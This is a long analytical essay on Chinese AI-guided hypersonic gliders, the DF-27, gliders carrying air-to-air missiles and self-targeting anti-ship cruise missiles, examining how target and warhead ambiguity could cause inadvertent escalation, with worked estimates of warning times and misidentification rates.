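Headlines about Chinese AI and hypersonic weapons are often about uses other than steering. *AI on its way to replacing humans in hypersonic weapon design*, a South China Morning Post article by Stephen Chen, describes a system that analyses wind-tunnel data. It could help engineers design a glider but would not fly on one. Chen's *China military researchers pinpoint AI for hypersonic weapons accuracy* reports a proposal by PLA scientists to hand flight control to AI, which they thought could make hypersonic weapons more than ten times as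 accurate. They called the idea feasible with current technology, though it would need a lot of computing power. If it worked, the greater accuracy would reduce one danger, that of hitting an unintended target.

### What the papers show

Saalman's survey is seven years old, but it covers far more Chinese writing than the later reviews. It draws on over 300 articles from universities and military institutes, some of them by Rocket Force engineers. Only one article focused explicitly on intercepting gliders. A decade earlier, Chinese technical writers had concentrated on countermeasures because they worried about American plans for fast conventional strikes. Saalman interpreted the change as a shift towards attack.

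The count of one excludes at least three other Chinese papers in Saalman's footnotes on tracking gliders or predicting their paths, which a defender has to do before an interceptor can hit them.

Saalman also inferred that a nuclear payload could not be ruled out, because engineers trying to defeat American missile defences might be preparing a way to deliver nuclear warheads. Conversations with PLA generals and admirals strengthened this suspicion. The inference is weak for the DF-17. A 2018 Chinese paper that Saalman quotes gives aircraft carrier groups and strategic command centres as examples of defended targets, and a conventional missile would also have to get past those defences.

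In *Anti-Interception Guidance for Hypersonic Glide Vehicle* (2022), Jiang, Nan and colleagues at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics and Southeast University used reinforcement learning to guide a glider as interceptors close in on it. They believed they were the first to do this. They object to fixing the route before launch because an advanced interceptor may recognise the standard patterns of turns. Their software is meant to get the glider past the interceptors and then back to a chosen point with enough speed to continue its mission.

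The researchers tested the software only in a computer simulation, with one generic glider against two interceptors over about 200 kilometres. Their improved training method beat the standard one. But the simulated glider followed every command perfectly and could move only forwards, up and down. The test therefore did not cover sideways turns, which cause most of the doubt over a glider's destination. The researchers also fixed the end point in advance, so the software chose the path but not the target.

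*Game Guidance Method for Flight Vehicle based on Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained for a hypersonic vehicle that has a companion vehicle to help defend it against interceptors. The researchers also tested their software by numerical simulation. They work at Sun Yat-sen University and the Beijing Institute of Space Long March Vehicle, which appear to be two of the institutions behind the 2018 paper that Saalman quotes. If so, part of China's state rocket industry has stayed interested in this work for seven years. That makes the research harder to dismiss as an academic exercise, but it is not evidence that the software has ever flown.

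### From a paper to a missile

Osborn looked for signs that the Nanjing research had reached the DF-17 or the longer-range DF-27, and found intent but no proof. The main clue is a September 2025 article in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which credits the DF-17 with "stronger defense penetrating capability". Osborn thinks the phrase could refer to software like Nanjing's or be an exaggeration. Either way, it is weak evidence, because the passage describes the missile that China first paraded in 2019, three years before the Nanjing paper came out, and any glider is harder to intercept than an ordinary ballistic missile.

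Osborn also doubts that the software would handle conditions absent from its training, and suggests that a defender might mislead it with false information. The software is also hard to test. Engineers can easily run a million simulated flights, but every real flight uses up a glider, so they have few chances to discover where the simulation is wrong.

The review is one author's opinion and rests largely on a single technical paper and articles in state newspapers. It found no proof, but that is weak evidence about what secret programmes have achieved. Published research can also make a programme look more advanced than it is. Acton (Carnegie Endowment, 2017) noted Saalman's earlier finding that open Chinese writing on gliders drew very heavily on open American writing. A Chinese paper on a technique may show only that its authors read about it in an American journal.

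The closest thing to a product is the YKJ-1000, a missile from the private Beijing company Lingkong Tianxing Technology. Mandal and Udoshi report in *Chinese firm develops new hypersonic missile*, written for the defence publisher Janes, that the company claims the missile identifies targets and evades interception automatically. "Automatically" could equally describe a fixed series of turns or turns that a program learned to make. Company footage appears to show the missile hitting a target on land in a test at an unspecified time and place. The Janes report mentions no military buyer.

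The defences this software would have to beat are also unfinished. The United States is developing the Glide Phase Interceptor to hit gliders in the middle of their flight. DefenseScoop reported in 2026 that delivery is due in the 2030s, possibly with an interim weapon before then, while Osborn thinks it could arrive as early as 2029. Until one of these weapons is in service, China has less reason to accept the risks of unreliable software, although American ships and bases already have interceptors for the last part of a missile's flight.

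### Taiwan, Okinawa or Luzon

Suppose an infrared satellite detects a DF-17 launch near Fuzhou, in Fujian province. Taipei is about 250 kilometres to the southeast. The American air base on Okinawa, in Japan, is about 850 kilometres to the east, and northern Luzon, in the Philippines, is about the same distance to the south. All three are well within the missile's range of around 2,000 kilometres. If the missile were ballistic, a radar crew could estimate its landing point soon after the engine stopped. With a glider, the officer on watch may not know for some minutes whether China has attacked Taiwan or has widened the war to a country that the United States is bound by treaty to defend.

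How long the doubt lasts depends on how tightly the glider can turn, which is not public. At a steady speed v, the tightest turn has a radius of

r = v² / a

where a is the greatest sideways acceleration the glider can manage. At three kilometres a second and twice the pull of gravity, the radius is about 460 kilometres. To keep the sums simple, put Okinawa due east and Luzon due south, both 850 kilometres away, and let the glider set off southeast, towards Taiwan. It can still reach Okinawa or Luzon only if it starts to turn within the first 165 kilometres, which takes less than a minute. If it can manage three times the pull of gravity, both remain possible for about 520 kilometres, or nearly three minutes, by which time it has flown past Taiwan. These figures leave out the speed that a glider loses in turning, so they give only a sense of scale.

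The glider's shape, strength and speed limit the area it can reach, and AI does not enlarge that area. The same limits apply to a DF-17 flying a programmed route.

### When the missile chooses its own turns

Software that steers in flight would make the glider's turns less informative. Assume that the defender at first considers the three destinations equally likely. On programmed routes, 80% of gliders bound for Luzon turn south early, compared with 20% of those bound for Taiwan and 10% of those bound for Okinawa. After seeing an early turn south, the defender should put the chance of Luzon at

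0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 73%

Now suppose that gliders also turn to avoid interceptors, so that 40% of those bound for Taiwan and 40% of those bound for Okinawa turn south early. The chance of Luzon becomes

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 50%

An officer who still relied on the old pattern would be too confident that the Philippines was under attack. The defender might even have caused the turn. An American ship could fire at a glider bound for Okinawa, see it turn south, and warn Manila of an attack that nobody had ordered.

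James Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 article on AI and nuclear stability, describes the further possibility of software correcting a missile's course because the target has moved. If the target is a ship, the correction might be small. But if software could switch a glider from one target to another, which the Nanjing software does not do, even a correct estimate of the glider's destination could become wrong halfway through the flight.

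Chinese planners would also know less about the vehicle's path. They can check a fixed route beforehand and keep it away from Japanese or Philippine territory. With software that reacts to interceptors, they would know the intended target and any limits they had set on the turns, but not the path, which would depend on when and from where the other side fired.

This matters most if Beijing wants to keep a strike limited. It could tell Washington that a missile was heading for a Taiwanese air base but could not promise that the glider would not turn towards Okinawa on the way. Chinese officers following the flight might be unable to tell an evasive turn from a fault. A glider that lost too much speed avoiding interceptors could also fall short and hit a town or a ship, escalating the conflict by accident.

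Engineers could reduce these risks by forbidding the glider to turn into certain areas, but that would make it easier to intercept. The Nanjing group made returning to the planned point part of the software's task, so they at least wanted the glider to dodge without straying off course.

Learning software can help the defender too. The Star's *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI to predict course of hypersonic* (2022) reported that scientists at China's Air Force Early Warning Academy had built AI that estimates an incoming glider's course and gives the defence three minutes' lead. On a flight of about five minutes to Okinawa, that would mean identifying the likely target two minutes after launch. Japan or the United States could build something similar. Because such a program learns from past flights in its training data, it would probably do better against programmed routes than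 against a glider that reacts. If both sides used learning software, destination ambiguity could grow or shrink.

### How much AI adds to the danger

Johnson argues more broadly that AI is unlikely to transform the strategic balance by itself and will mainly amplify dangers that advanced weapons already pose. War was becoming faster, and nuclear and conventional forces more entangled, even without AI. A defender facing a hypersonic weapon can't be sure which country it is heading for, what it will strike there or what it carries, and Johnson expects leaders to assume the worst. By making these weapons more capable, AI would make those doubts more serious. Leaders also act on what they think a rival's AI can do, and fear of falling behind may push states to field AI before it is safe.

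The Chinese research fits most of this. The Nanjing software would worsen an existing uncertainty without creating a new one. Osborn's review also shows how beliefs can go beyond the evidence, since one university paper and a vague newspaper phrase were enough to raise the question of whether the DF-17 can already dodge interceptors.

Johnson argues less convincingly that close encounters near Taiwan and in the East and South China Seas would become "more complicated, accident-prone, and destabilizing" if China put AI into its cruise missiles and gliders. Those encounters involve ships and aircraft that meet at short range, whereas a glider is not involved until someone decides to launch it.

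A common reply to fears about hypersonic weapons is that their speed is not new. Krause, Peh and Warren, in *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, cite the physicist Christopher Chyba, who pointed out that long-range ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speeds. This is also true at the DF-17's range. By the simple range formula, a ballistic missile needs a speed of at least 4.4 kilometres a second, or about Mach 13, to fly 2,000 kilometres, while the DF-17 reportedly approaches Mach 10. The ballistic missile would arrive after 11 or 12 minutes, about the same as TWZ's estimate for the glider.

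Krause and colleagues conclude that Chinese hypersonic weapons will do little to weaken American nuclear deterrence, because China can already overwhelm American homeland missile defences and the weapons are poorly suited to destroying American nuclear forces. Montgomery and Yoshihara (2023), in *Speeding Toward Instability?*, argue that uncertainty about a missile's payload or target does not by itself explain why anyone would use nuclear weapons. Leaders whose nuclear forces can survive an attack can wait to see what the missile hits. They would probably respond with nuclear weapons only if they feared losing the ability to retaliate or needed to limit the damage from further strikes. Very short warning might also paralyse them rather than provoke them.

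Montgomery and Yoshihara see a greater danger in China's growing stock of regional nuclear weapons, which Beijing might use to threaten Washington into staying out of a war over Taiwan. Beijing would make such a threat deliberately, and software that steers a glider would have little effect on that decision.

The reply is persuasive for nuclear war between the two homelands. The DF-17 cannot reach the continental United States, so no president would have to decide whether American nuclear missiles could survive a DF-17 strike. The reply is weaker within the region, because a glider's main advantages are flying low and turning, so radar crews detect it late and struggle to predict its path. Krause and colleagues themselves expect Chinese hypersonic weapons to weaken regional missile defences and make it harder for the United States to control escalation.

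Commanders can also miscalculate without considering nuclear weapons. In the few minutes before a glider lands, an American commander who believed that China had attacked Japan might ask permission to strike missile launchers on the Chinese mainland. Some of those launchers could be DF-26s with nuclear warheads. Montgomery and Yoshihara's point that leaders don't have to act immediately applies here too, but only if those leaders have told their commanders to wait.

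## The DF-27 and glide vehicles aimed at aircraft: what a defender can tell after launch

The DF-17 threatens American forces in Asia, but the DF-27 can also reach American soil. The Department of War's December 2025 report lists it as a fielded conventional missile with a range of 5,000 to 8,000 kilometres, for targets on land and at sea. Erickson (2025) notes in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM* that the upper figure covers Alaska, Hawaii and parts of the continental United States. By his account, China is the first country publicly assessed to have a conventional intercontinental missile in service. The DF-27 only just qualifies as intercontinental, since the usual threshold is 5,500 kilometres.

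Mark Schneider, an analyst at the National Institute for Public Policy quoted in The Washington Times, writes that every Chinese strategic missile is nuclear-armed, with the possible exception of the DF-27. Before the DF-27 entered service, an American officer who saw a Chinese missile heading for Hawaii could assume that its warhead was nuclear. That assumption could now be wrong, but officers would still tend to make it out of habit.

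China seems to have wanted such a weapon for some time. Erickson cites a 2020 textbook for senior PLA officers, which predicted that conventional missiles able to strike precisely anywhere in the world would become an important part of the major powers' arsenals.

Erickson also warns that missile families with both nuclear-capable and conventional versions could increase "the risk of warhead ambiguity or misinterpretation in a crisis", and he counts the DF-27 among them. He thinks the danger is growing because Xi Jinping wants more military options at many levels of a conflict, particularly over Taiwan, while China has so far been unwilling to hold sustained talks on reducing missile risks. He does not explain how a mistake would happen, so it is unclear from his warning how likely one is.

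A DF-27 strike could also cause inadvertent escalation even if American officers correctly identified the missile and its warhead. Beijing might see a conventional strike on an airfield in Hawaii as a fair response to American strikes on airfields in China, while Washington might see any missile landing on an American state as a far more serious step.

### Is there a nuclear version?

The Pentagon's 2024 report, as quoted by Erickson, said that the DF-27 "may have" a glider option "in addition to" conventional land-attack, conventional anti-ship and nuclear payloads. It is unclear from this wording whether only the glider is in doubt or the other payloads, including the nuclear one, are too. The 2025 report does not list the DF-27 among China's nuclear weapons.

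The July 2026 inventory in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists does not include the DF-27 either. The omission is telling because the inventory's compilers had a way to list a doubtful nuclear weapon, even one about which they know very little. They list the DF-61, a new mobile missile, with question marks instead of numbers of launchers and warheads.

The main public evidence for a nuclear version is therefore one loosely worded sentence from 2024, and no public source identifies a unit that has nuclear DF-27s.

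In 2020, Acton proposed that the United States, China and Russia agree not to acquire intercontinental missiles whose warheads an opponent could not identify. He was partly concerned that a state might misidentify a warhead and attack the missile before launch. The United States would be more tempted to do this if the missile could reach American territory. Acton adds that a state that misjudges a weapon before launch will probably still misjudge it afterwards. If American analysts had spent weeks treating a DF-27 unit as nuclear, few would change their minds in the half hour after it fired.

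### From launch to impact

Suppose China fires a DF-27 at Hawaii, roughly 8,000 kilometres away, during a war over Taiwan. American officers would first learn of the launch from infrared satellites, which can detect a rocket's exhaust from high orbit. According to the Department of War, China's own satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. American satellites are probably no slower. From the exhaust, analysts can work out the launch site, heading and number of missiles, and perhaps the type of rocket.

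Once the engine stops, there is no more exhaust to detect, and the officers have to track the missile itself. Large radars can follow a ballistic warhead, but a glider stays below the horizon of most of them. Satellites can in principle still follow the glider because friction with the air heats its skin, but it is much fainter than a burning rocket. The United States is building a network of low-orbit satellites to track gliders.

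Once they have a track, the officers can predict a target area. For a glider this area stays wide, and it could contain both an aircraft carrier and the bases on Hawaii. Because the DF-27 has an anti-ship version, either could be the target, and an attack on a warship would look like an attack on an American state for much of the flight.

A defender could not be sure what warhead the missile carried until it hit. Before then, circumstances such as which unit fired, how many missiles it fired and what kind of war was already under way would be better clues than the missile's flight.

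### How much warning the horizon allows

The rough formula for a ground radar's horizon, √(2rh), works for a glider but comes out nearly 300 kilometres too long for a ballistic warhead 1,200 kilometres up. The exact distance along the surface is

d = r · arccos( r / (r + h) )

where r is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres, and h is the object's height. A glider at 50 kilometres still comes into view about 800 kilometres away, and at 5 kilometres per second it arrives 160 seconds later. The ballistic warhead, near the top of an efficient path to a target 8,000 kilometres away, comes into view at about 3,600 kilometres. At the same speed, it arrives after 12 minutes.

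The table adds a radar 1,000 kilometres closer to China, perhaps on a ship, and an infrared satellite whose alert arrives four minutes after launch. Its figures are based on an assumed steady speed of 5 kilometres per second over the whole 8,000 kilometres.

| Source of the warning | Time left, glider | Time left, ballistic warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Radar at the target | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 12 minutes |
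| Radar 1,000 km closer to China | 6 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Infrared satellite | About 23 minutes | About 23 minutes |

A real glider would probably give more radar warning than this, because the air slows it throughout the flight. In *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, Acton (2015) used a simple model of such flights to calculate warning times. From American test data, he estimated that the experimental Hypersonic Technology Vehicle-2 glider produced 2.6 times as much lift as drag. At that ratio, a glider would slow from 5 to 4 kilometres per second over about 1,800 kilometres. Defense Tech Insights' *Separating Hype from Hardware* (2024) describes a leaked intelligence briefing in which a DF-27 test glider covered about 2,100 kilometres in 12 minutes, an average of 2.9 kilometres per second. At that speed, a radar at the target would give about four and a half minutes of warning.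 Neither the briefing nor the website is a strong source, but the speed is plausible for a glider.

Infrared satellites therefore remove most of the glider's advantage in surprise, but a glider still leaves less time for radar to confirm the attack. Korda says the United States and Russia rely on two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before they authorise a nuclear reply. In this example, a radar at the target can confirm the satellite warning 12 minutes before impact for a ballistic warhead, but less than three minutes before impact for a glider. A president who waited for radar to confirm a glider attack would have almost no time to launch anything before impact, and launching sooner would mean relying on satellites alone. Radars closer to China would allow earlier confirmation, provided the glider didn't steer around them.

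### Why a single missile is unlikely to bring a nuclear reply

The extra 20 minutes of warning from satellites give a defender time to order a nuclear reply before the missile lands, when its payload is still unknown. The defender could therefore mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one and reply with nuclear weapons. If the only warning came from a radar at the target, there would be no time to order a reply before the explosion showed what the missile had carried.

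Acton argued in 2020 that only the United States and Russia had the equipment and procedures to let their leaders order a nuclear counterstrike before incoming warheads exploded. To do that, a country has to detect the attack within minutes, keep some of its missiles ready to fire, and be able to reach its leader and pass on the order while the incoming missiles are still in flight. A country that lacks even one of these will learn what the missile carried before it can respond. A mistake about a missile in flight could therefore lead to nuclear war only if the United States or Russia was involved. In a note, Acton suggested that it would probably take a conflict between the two.

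Even those two countries would essentially have time only to choose between doing nothing and launching a nuclear response, according to Acton. He thinks a nuclear response would be unlikely, partly because organising one so quickly is technically hard. The two countries could also try to shoot the missile down, but their leaders would probably need to have authorised local commanders in advance.

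Specialists disagree about how unlikely this is. Those Acton calls optimists say that a country facing a small attack has no rational reason to fire at once, because its nuclear forces are not in danger. Pessimists answer that its leaders might mistake the small attack for the start of a large one, and that even a slight chance of nuclear war is too much. Acton finds this debate rancorous and static, and has little evidence to settle it. The nearest real case was in 1995, when Russia briefly mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for an American nuclear missile. That happened in peacetime, there is little direct evidence of what Russian leaders believed, and specialists still disagree about what the incident means.

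For a single DF-27, the optimists have the better argument. The United States keeps about 400 nuclear missiles in separate silos and more on submarines at sea. One warhead could destroy at most one silo, about 0.25 per cent of the land-based missiles. An attacker trying to disarm the United States would gain almost nothing from firing one missile, even a nuclear one, and would give up surprise. A president can therefore wait to find out whether the warhead is nuclear.

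A real conventional attack, however, would probably involve more than one missile, because conventional warheads have to land close to their targets and some will fail or be intercepted. Suppose each DF-27 has a 50% chance of destroying its target. China would need four missiles for a 94% chance of destroying each target, and 40 to attack ten targets. Forty missiles heading for Hawaii and the Pacific coast would look much more like the start of a nuclear war than a single missile would. They still could not disarm the United States, but it would be harder to dismiss the pessimists' fear that more would follow.

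The choice of target could matter as much as the number of missiles. Alaska is within the DF-27's range and has one of the radars that would warn the United States of a nuclear attack. China might have a conventional reason to destroy that radar, since it also helps American missile defences. Officers in Washington could see its loss as an attempt to blind them before a larger attack.

China's position has also changed since Acton noted that it might be moving towards the ability to respond before impact. The Department of War now reports that China has large ground radars that can probably check what its infrared satellites detect, and that in December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as it would need to do to respond before impact. Korda concludes that, if this is accurate, China is developing a warning system that works much like the American and Russian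 ones. The optimists' argument would be weaker for Chinese leaders facing an approaching American conventional missile, because China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, so losing some while it waited would matter more.

### Gliders that carry air-to-air missiles

The Straits Times (2026), in *China develops missile to target planes thousands of kilometres away*, carried a Bloomberg report that China has developed gliders that can launch air-to-air missiles. The weapons would threaten aircraft that normally stay far from the fighting, including tankers, radar planes and flying command posts such as the American E-4B. Bloomberg's source said some Chinese hypersonic cruise missiles could also attack aircraft. No other country is known to have a glider that carries air-to-air missiles.

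The account of the new weapons comes entirely from one unnamed person, whom Bloomberg described as having direct knowledge of the matter. The story gives no test date, photograph or military unit. It says that China has developed the weapon, which is a weaker claim than saying it is in service. The Department of War's 2025 report lists no such glider among fielded weapons, but it mainly covers 2024 and could have come too early to include it.

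China can already attack such aircraft with fighters. The Department of War lists the J-16 fighter with the PL-17 missile as a weapon against high-value aircraft, with a total reach of 1,400 kilometres, including about 1,000 flown by the fighter itself. Bloomberg puts the reach of the DF-17's glider at about 2,400 kilometres, almost to Guam, and that of the DF-27 at about 8,000. A glider would extend the existing threat to places where American crews now feel safe.

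Hitting an aircraft at that distance would be hard. Bloomberg puts the flight time at 20 minutes or more at maximum range. In 20 minutes, an aircraft flying at 900 kilometres per hour covers 300 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in an area almost the size of Italy. A warship at 30 knots would move less than 20 kilometres. The attacker would have to track the aircraft and send its new position to the glider in flight. Erickson notes that the hot, electrically charged gas around a very fast vehicle can interfere with guidance and communications, and that designers may have to give up some speed near the target to reduce the problem. The defender would therefore have several chances to disrupt the attack, by jamming the data link or changing the aircraft's course.

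The glider would also be easier to misinterpret than the fighter. Unlike a J-16 takeoff, a DF-27 launch sets off missile-warning satellites, and Bloomberg points out that a defender can mistake a ballistic missile launch for a nuclear attack. Officers on watch, looking for targets in the predicted area, would think first of the bases and ships on their maps and might not consider an aircraft passing through. If the missile were aimed at an E-4B flying near Guam, they would probably conclude that the target was Guam.

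### Why losing a command aircraft could look like preparation for nuclear war

The E-4B is a converted Boeing 747 from which the president or the defence secretary could direct American forces, including nuclear ones, if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. The US Air Force has four. In a conventional war, China might want to destroy one because it helps commanders run the fighting. But a country planning a nuclear first strike would also want to destroy it, so that nobody could order a reply.

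American leaders would see only the result, and it would be the same in both cases. Acton's 2018 article *Escalation Through Entanglement* is about this kind of problem, in which the vulnerability of command systems raises the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. The order of events would increase that risk. Satellites would first detect a missile that might be nuclear, and some 20 minutes later leaders would lose contact with the command post. Both events would be consistent with either a conventional attack on one aircraft or the first minutes of a nuclear war.

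The argument for tolerating a single missile is weaker here. One warhead could destroy one of 400 silos, but one air-to-air missile could destroy a quarter of the E-4B fleet and might kill someone involved in ordering or relaying a nuclear response. Leaders would fear losing the ability to retaliate much more after an attack on their means of giving orders than after a hit on an airfield. Montgomery and Yoshihara consider that fear one of the few likely reasons for early nuclear use.

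Losing one E-4B would not cut the president off from US nuclear forces, because the United States has other E-4Bs, command centres on the ground and a separate fleet of navy aircraft that can pass orders to its submarines. The loss would be more dangerous in a war where China had already jammed satellites and damaged communications, because American leaders would be less sure how much of the command system still worked. They might raise the alert level of their nuclear forces to protect them, and Beijing could interpret that as preparation for an American strike.

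Nothing in Bloomberg's account depends on AI, and the danger would exist with ordinary software. AI could make the weapon more practical by helping the targeting network find one aircraft among many and predict where it will be when the glider arrives. It could also cause a new kind of error if software in the air-to-air missile chose the target. Cargo airlines also fly the 747, on which the E-4B command post is based, so a seeker that identified targets by size and shape might pick a freighter. It might also destroy an E-4B when the Chinese crew had meant to hit a tanker, and Washington would have no way of knowing that nobody had chosen the E-4B as the target.

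## Cruise and anti-ship missiles that pick out their own targets

An anti-ship missile often has to find one warship in waters full of merchant ships. Chinese designers have talked for ten years about using AI to do this.

In August 2016, Wang Changqing told a Chinese state newspaper that future cruise missiles would have "a very high level of artificial intelligence and automation" (China Daily, *Nation's next generation of missiles to be highly flexible*, 2016). Wang ran the main design department in the cruise missile division of CASIC, a state missile maker, and his department had developed a large family of cruise missiles for the PLA. He said commanders would be able to control the future missiles in real time, fire and forget them, or give them new tasks in flight. He also claimed that China led the world in this field.

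Wang did not explain what the AI would do. The Strategist's *Is China hyping its ‘intelligent’ cruise missile capability?*, an Australian commentary, complained that Chinese sources had not clarified what the phrase meant. It could have covered ordinary programmed rules as well as machine learning. According to Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence giving weapons greater autonomy* (2017), outside observers guessed that China was responding to the US Navy's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile.

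Wang was more specific four years later. *Advantage Competition of Air and Space in Artificial Intelligence Era* (Wang, Xiao and Zhang, 2020) uses the American missile as its example of a weapon that can search for, identify, select and attack a target by itself. The three engineers recommend AI for missile guidance and expect software to take over part of the human role in planning so that operations move faster. They also want people and machines to share decisions, because people are more creative and flexible. But they do not describe any Chinese missile that selects its own targets, and most of their examples are American. The article is good evidence of what a senior missile designer wanted, but it does not show that the PLA has such a missile.

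### What is known about the missiles themselves

Public evidence about the seekers and data links of current Chinese missiles is thin. The YJ-18, which Chinese destroyers and submarines carry, flies most of its route at subsonic speed, then accelerates to supersonic speed. Outsiders generally assume that it finds ships with radar. Older missiles used programmed rules to find ships with radar, so a radar seeker is not evidence of machine learning. Outsiders have little evidence about the YJ-19 and CJ-1000 beyond the September 2025 parade, and a missile's shape can suggest its engine type but doesn't reveal its software.

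An anti-ship missile has to find a target that may have moved since launch. Suppose a missile flies 500 kilometres towards a ship that can move at 30 knots in any direction. At 900 kilometres per hour, the flight takes 33 minutes, and by then the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 3,000 square kilometres. At 1.5 kilometres per second, roughly five times the speed of sound, the flight takes less than six minutes and the circle shrinks to about 80 square kilometres.

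A slow missile therefore needs either updated target positions during flight or a seeker that can sort through everything in a large area. A hypersonic missile has fewer ships to sort through but less time to do it. If its seeker first detects them from 30 kilometres away, it has 20 seconds, compared with two minutes for the slow missile. A person watching through a data link could hardly correct a mistake in that time.

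### Could one of them be nuclear?

US Air Force intelligence once listed the CJ-10, China's main ground-launched cruise missile, as "conventional or nuclear". The Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025) says a 2018 Pentagon fact sheet credited China with air- and sea-launched nuclear cruise missiles without naming them. The Pentagon has not substantiated the claim. In 2023, Japan's defence ministry wrote that H-6 bombers were believed to be able to carry nuclear-capable cruise missiles. The federation's researchers concluded that China might have designed warheads for cruise missiles but had no nuclear cruise missiles in its active stockpile.

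The 2026 evidence supports the same conclusion. The brigade list in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) gives no nuclear role to the brigade at Liuzhou, which has a version of the CJ-10, or to the one at Linyi, which may have the newer CJ-100. The only possible nuclear cruise missile in its table of nuclear forces has a question mark beside it and would arm the H-20, a bomber that China is not expected to field until about 2030. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Pentagon has named the DF-26 and the H-6N bomber's missile as well suited to a low-yield nuclear warhead, and both are ballistic missiles.

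A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) raises the possibility that all of China's regional missiles, including cruise missiles, could carry nuclear warheads. It cites the retired Russian general Viktor Esin, who claimed in 2016 that 10–15% of DF-11s and 20–25% of DF-15s had nuclear warheads. But those are ballistic missiles, and the Bulletin lists no nuclear role for the brigades that have them. An American officer who saw CJ-10 launchers leaving their base would have good reason to treat them as conventional.

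Most of the remaining ambiguity comes from what is near the missiles, such as the bombers that carry them. China's H-6 bombers come in more than eight variants, and the Federation of American Scientists considers only the H-6N nuclear-capable. Other H-6s carry conventional cruise missiles. A radar operator who detected a group of H-6s at long range might not be able to tell which variant they were.

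Some Chinese cruise missiles may also be based near nuclear forces. At Yinchuan, in north-central China, the Bulletin lists a base for nuclear intercontinental missiles and a new base, finished in late 2024, that may house the CJ-100 cruise missile. The listed coordinates are about 16 kilometres apart. Both entries are uncertain, but if they are right, Chinese leaders could mistake an American strike on the cruise missiles for an attack on their nuclear forces.

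Wang's plans could make future missiles more ambiguous. He wanted a modular design that would let commanders assemble each missile for a particular job. A Chinese magazine editor told China Daily that such a missile could change its destructive power, range and way of flying. Neither man mentioned nuclear warheads, but the DF-26 shows that outsiders find it much harder to rule out a nuclear role once a missile can take different warheads.

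### From an area of sea to a single ship

An anti-ship missile fired at an area instead of a known position has to select its own target. Before launch, planners load a route, the boundaries of the search area and a description of the intended target. Near the area, the seeker switches on and detects objects that stand out from the water. Automatic target recognition software then scores each object by how closely it resembles the warships in its stored descriptions or training examples. It discards objects that score below a threshold and ranks the rest by the planners' priorities, perhaps aircraft carriers before destroyers. The missile then steers towards the highest-ranked object.

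Wang's three modes differ in how much a person can intervene after launch. Under real-time control, an operator can see what the missile is approaching and correct its choice of target. If commanders can only send new tasks in flight, they can redirect the missile when another sensor shows that the target has moved, and perhaps call off the attack. With fire-and-forget, no one can intervene after launch.

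If an enemy jams the data link, the other two modes also become fire-and-forget. Engineers therefore have to decide in advance whether a missile that loses contact should continue its attack or crash into the sea. Public sources do not show what Chinese engineers have decided, but many Chinese specialists worry about the links. Bresnick (2024), in *China’s Military AI Roadblocks*, analysed 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, about a third of them by people affiliated with the PLA. Several warned that links, mainly those to drones, could suffer from jamming, delays and too little capacity. Some proposed making the machines more autonomous so that they would depend less on communications. If missile designers did the same, people would have the least control over the missiles in the heaviest fighting, when jamming is worst.

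Recognizing targets at sea is also harder in a war than in a test. Waves and rain reflect radar, and fog and cloud weaken infrared images. A small floating decoy with metal reflectors can return as strong a radar echo as a large ship. Software that examines an object's shape may distinguish such a decoy from a ship, but an enemy can design patterns or signals that fool machine-learning software. The Chinese authors whom Bresnick read worried about false targets and camouflage, and noted that military ships are hard to tell from civilian ones in crowded waters.

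They also doubted that China had enough good examples to train such software. China has no recent war to learn from, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real combat. Experts from a naval academy in Dalian wrote that some military data existed only on paper. Others pointed out that nobody could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, and some called for standard data sets for testing AI-enabled missiles. These writers may not have known about secret programmes, and their articles are at least four years old. But better software would not by itself solve the shortage of wartime data.

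### Five warships and 200 merchant ships

Suppose the software correctly labels 95% of warships and wrongly labels only 2% of merchant ships as warships. The missile's search area contains 5 warships and 200 merchant ships. On average, the software will label 4.75 of the warships correctly, but it will also label 4 merchant ships as warships. The share of "warship" labels that are wrong is

(0.02 × 200) / (0.95 × 5 + 0.02 × 200) = 4 / 8.75 ≈ 46%

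Merchant ships outnumber warships 40 to 1, so nearly half the ships this software labeled as warships would be merchant ships, even though its manufacturer could truthfully advertise it as 98% accurate on merchant ships.

The assumptions in the table change one at a time. In bad weather, the software finds 80% of the warships and mislabels 5% of the merchant ships. In the last row, the enemy has put out ten decoys and half of them work.

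| Search area, always with 5 warships | Warships found | False "warships" | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 merchant ships | 4.75 | 0.4 | 8% |
| 200 merchant ships | 4.75 | 4 | 46% |
| 500 merchant ships | 4.75 | 10 | 68% |
| 200 merchant ships, bad weather | 4 | 10 | 71% |
| 200 merchant ships and 10 decoys | 4.75 | 9 | 65% |

If four missiles each picked at random from the labels in the second row, the chance that at least one would head for a merchant ship would be 1 − 0.543⁴, or about 91%. A real missile would probably pick the object with the highest score or the one closest to where planners expected the target, and either rule should reduce the risk. But identical missiles would tend to make the same errors. If the software mistook a tanker for a warship, all four missiles might go for it, and four hits would look like a deliberate attack to the tanker's owners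 and their government.

A missile can also classify a ship correctly and still hit the wrong one. Japan's largest destroyers closely resemble the American class they are based on. If China were fighting the United States and wanted to keep Japan out of the war, a seeker that reliably distinguished warships from tankers could still hit a Japanese destroyer. Tokyo could not easily find out that nobody in Beijing had chosen the target.

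### The targeting network

The number of merchant ships in the search area depends on how precisely the rest of the PLA has located the target. If satellites and aircraft could narrow the area until it held the same 5 warships and only 10 merchant ships, the share of wrong labels would fall from 46% to 4%, with no change to the seeker. The PLA's effort to use AI is also much better documented for this network of satellites and aircraft than for the missiles.

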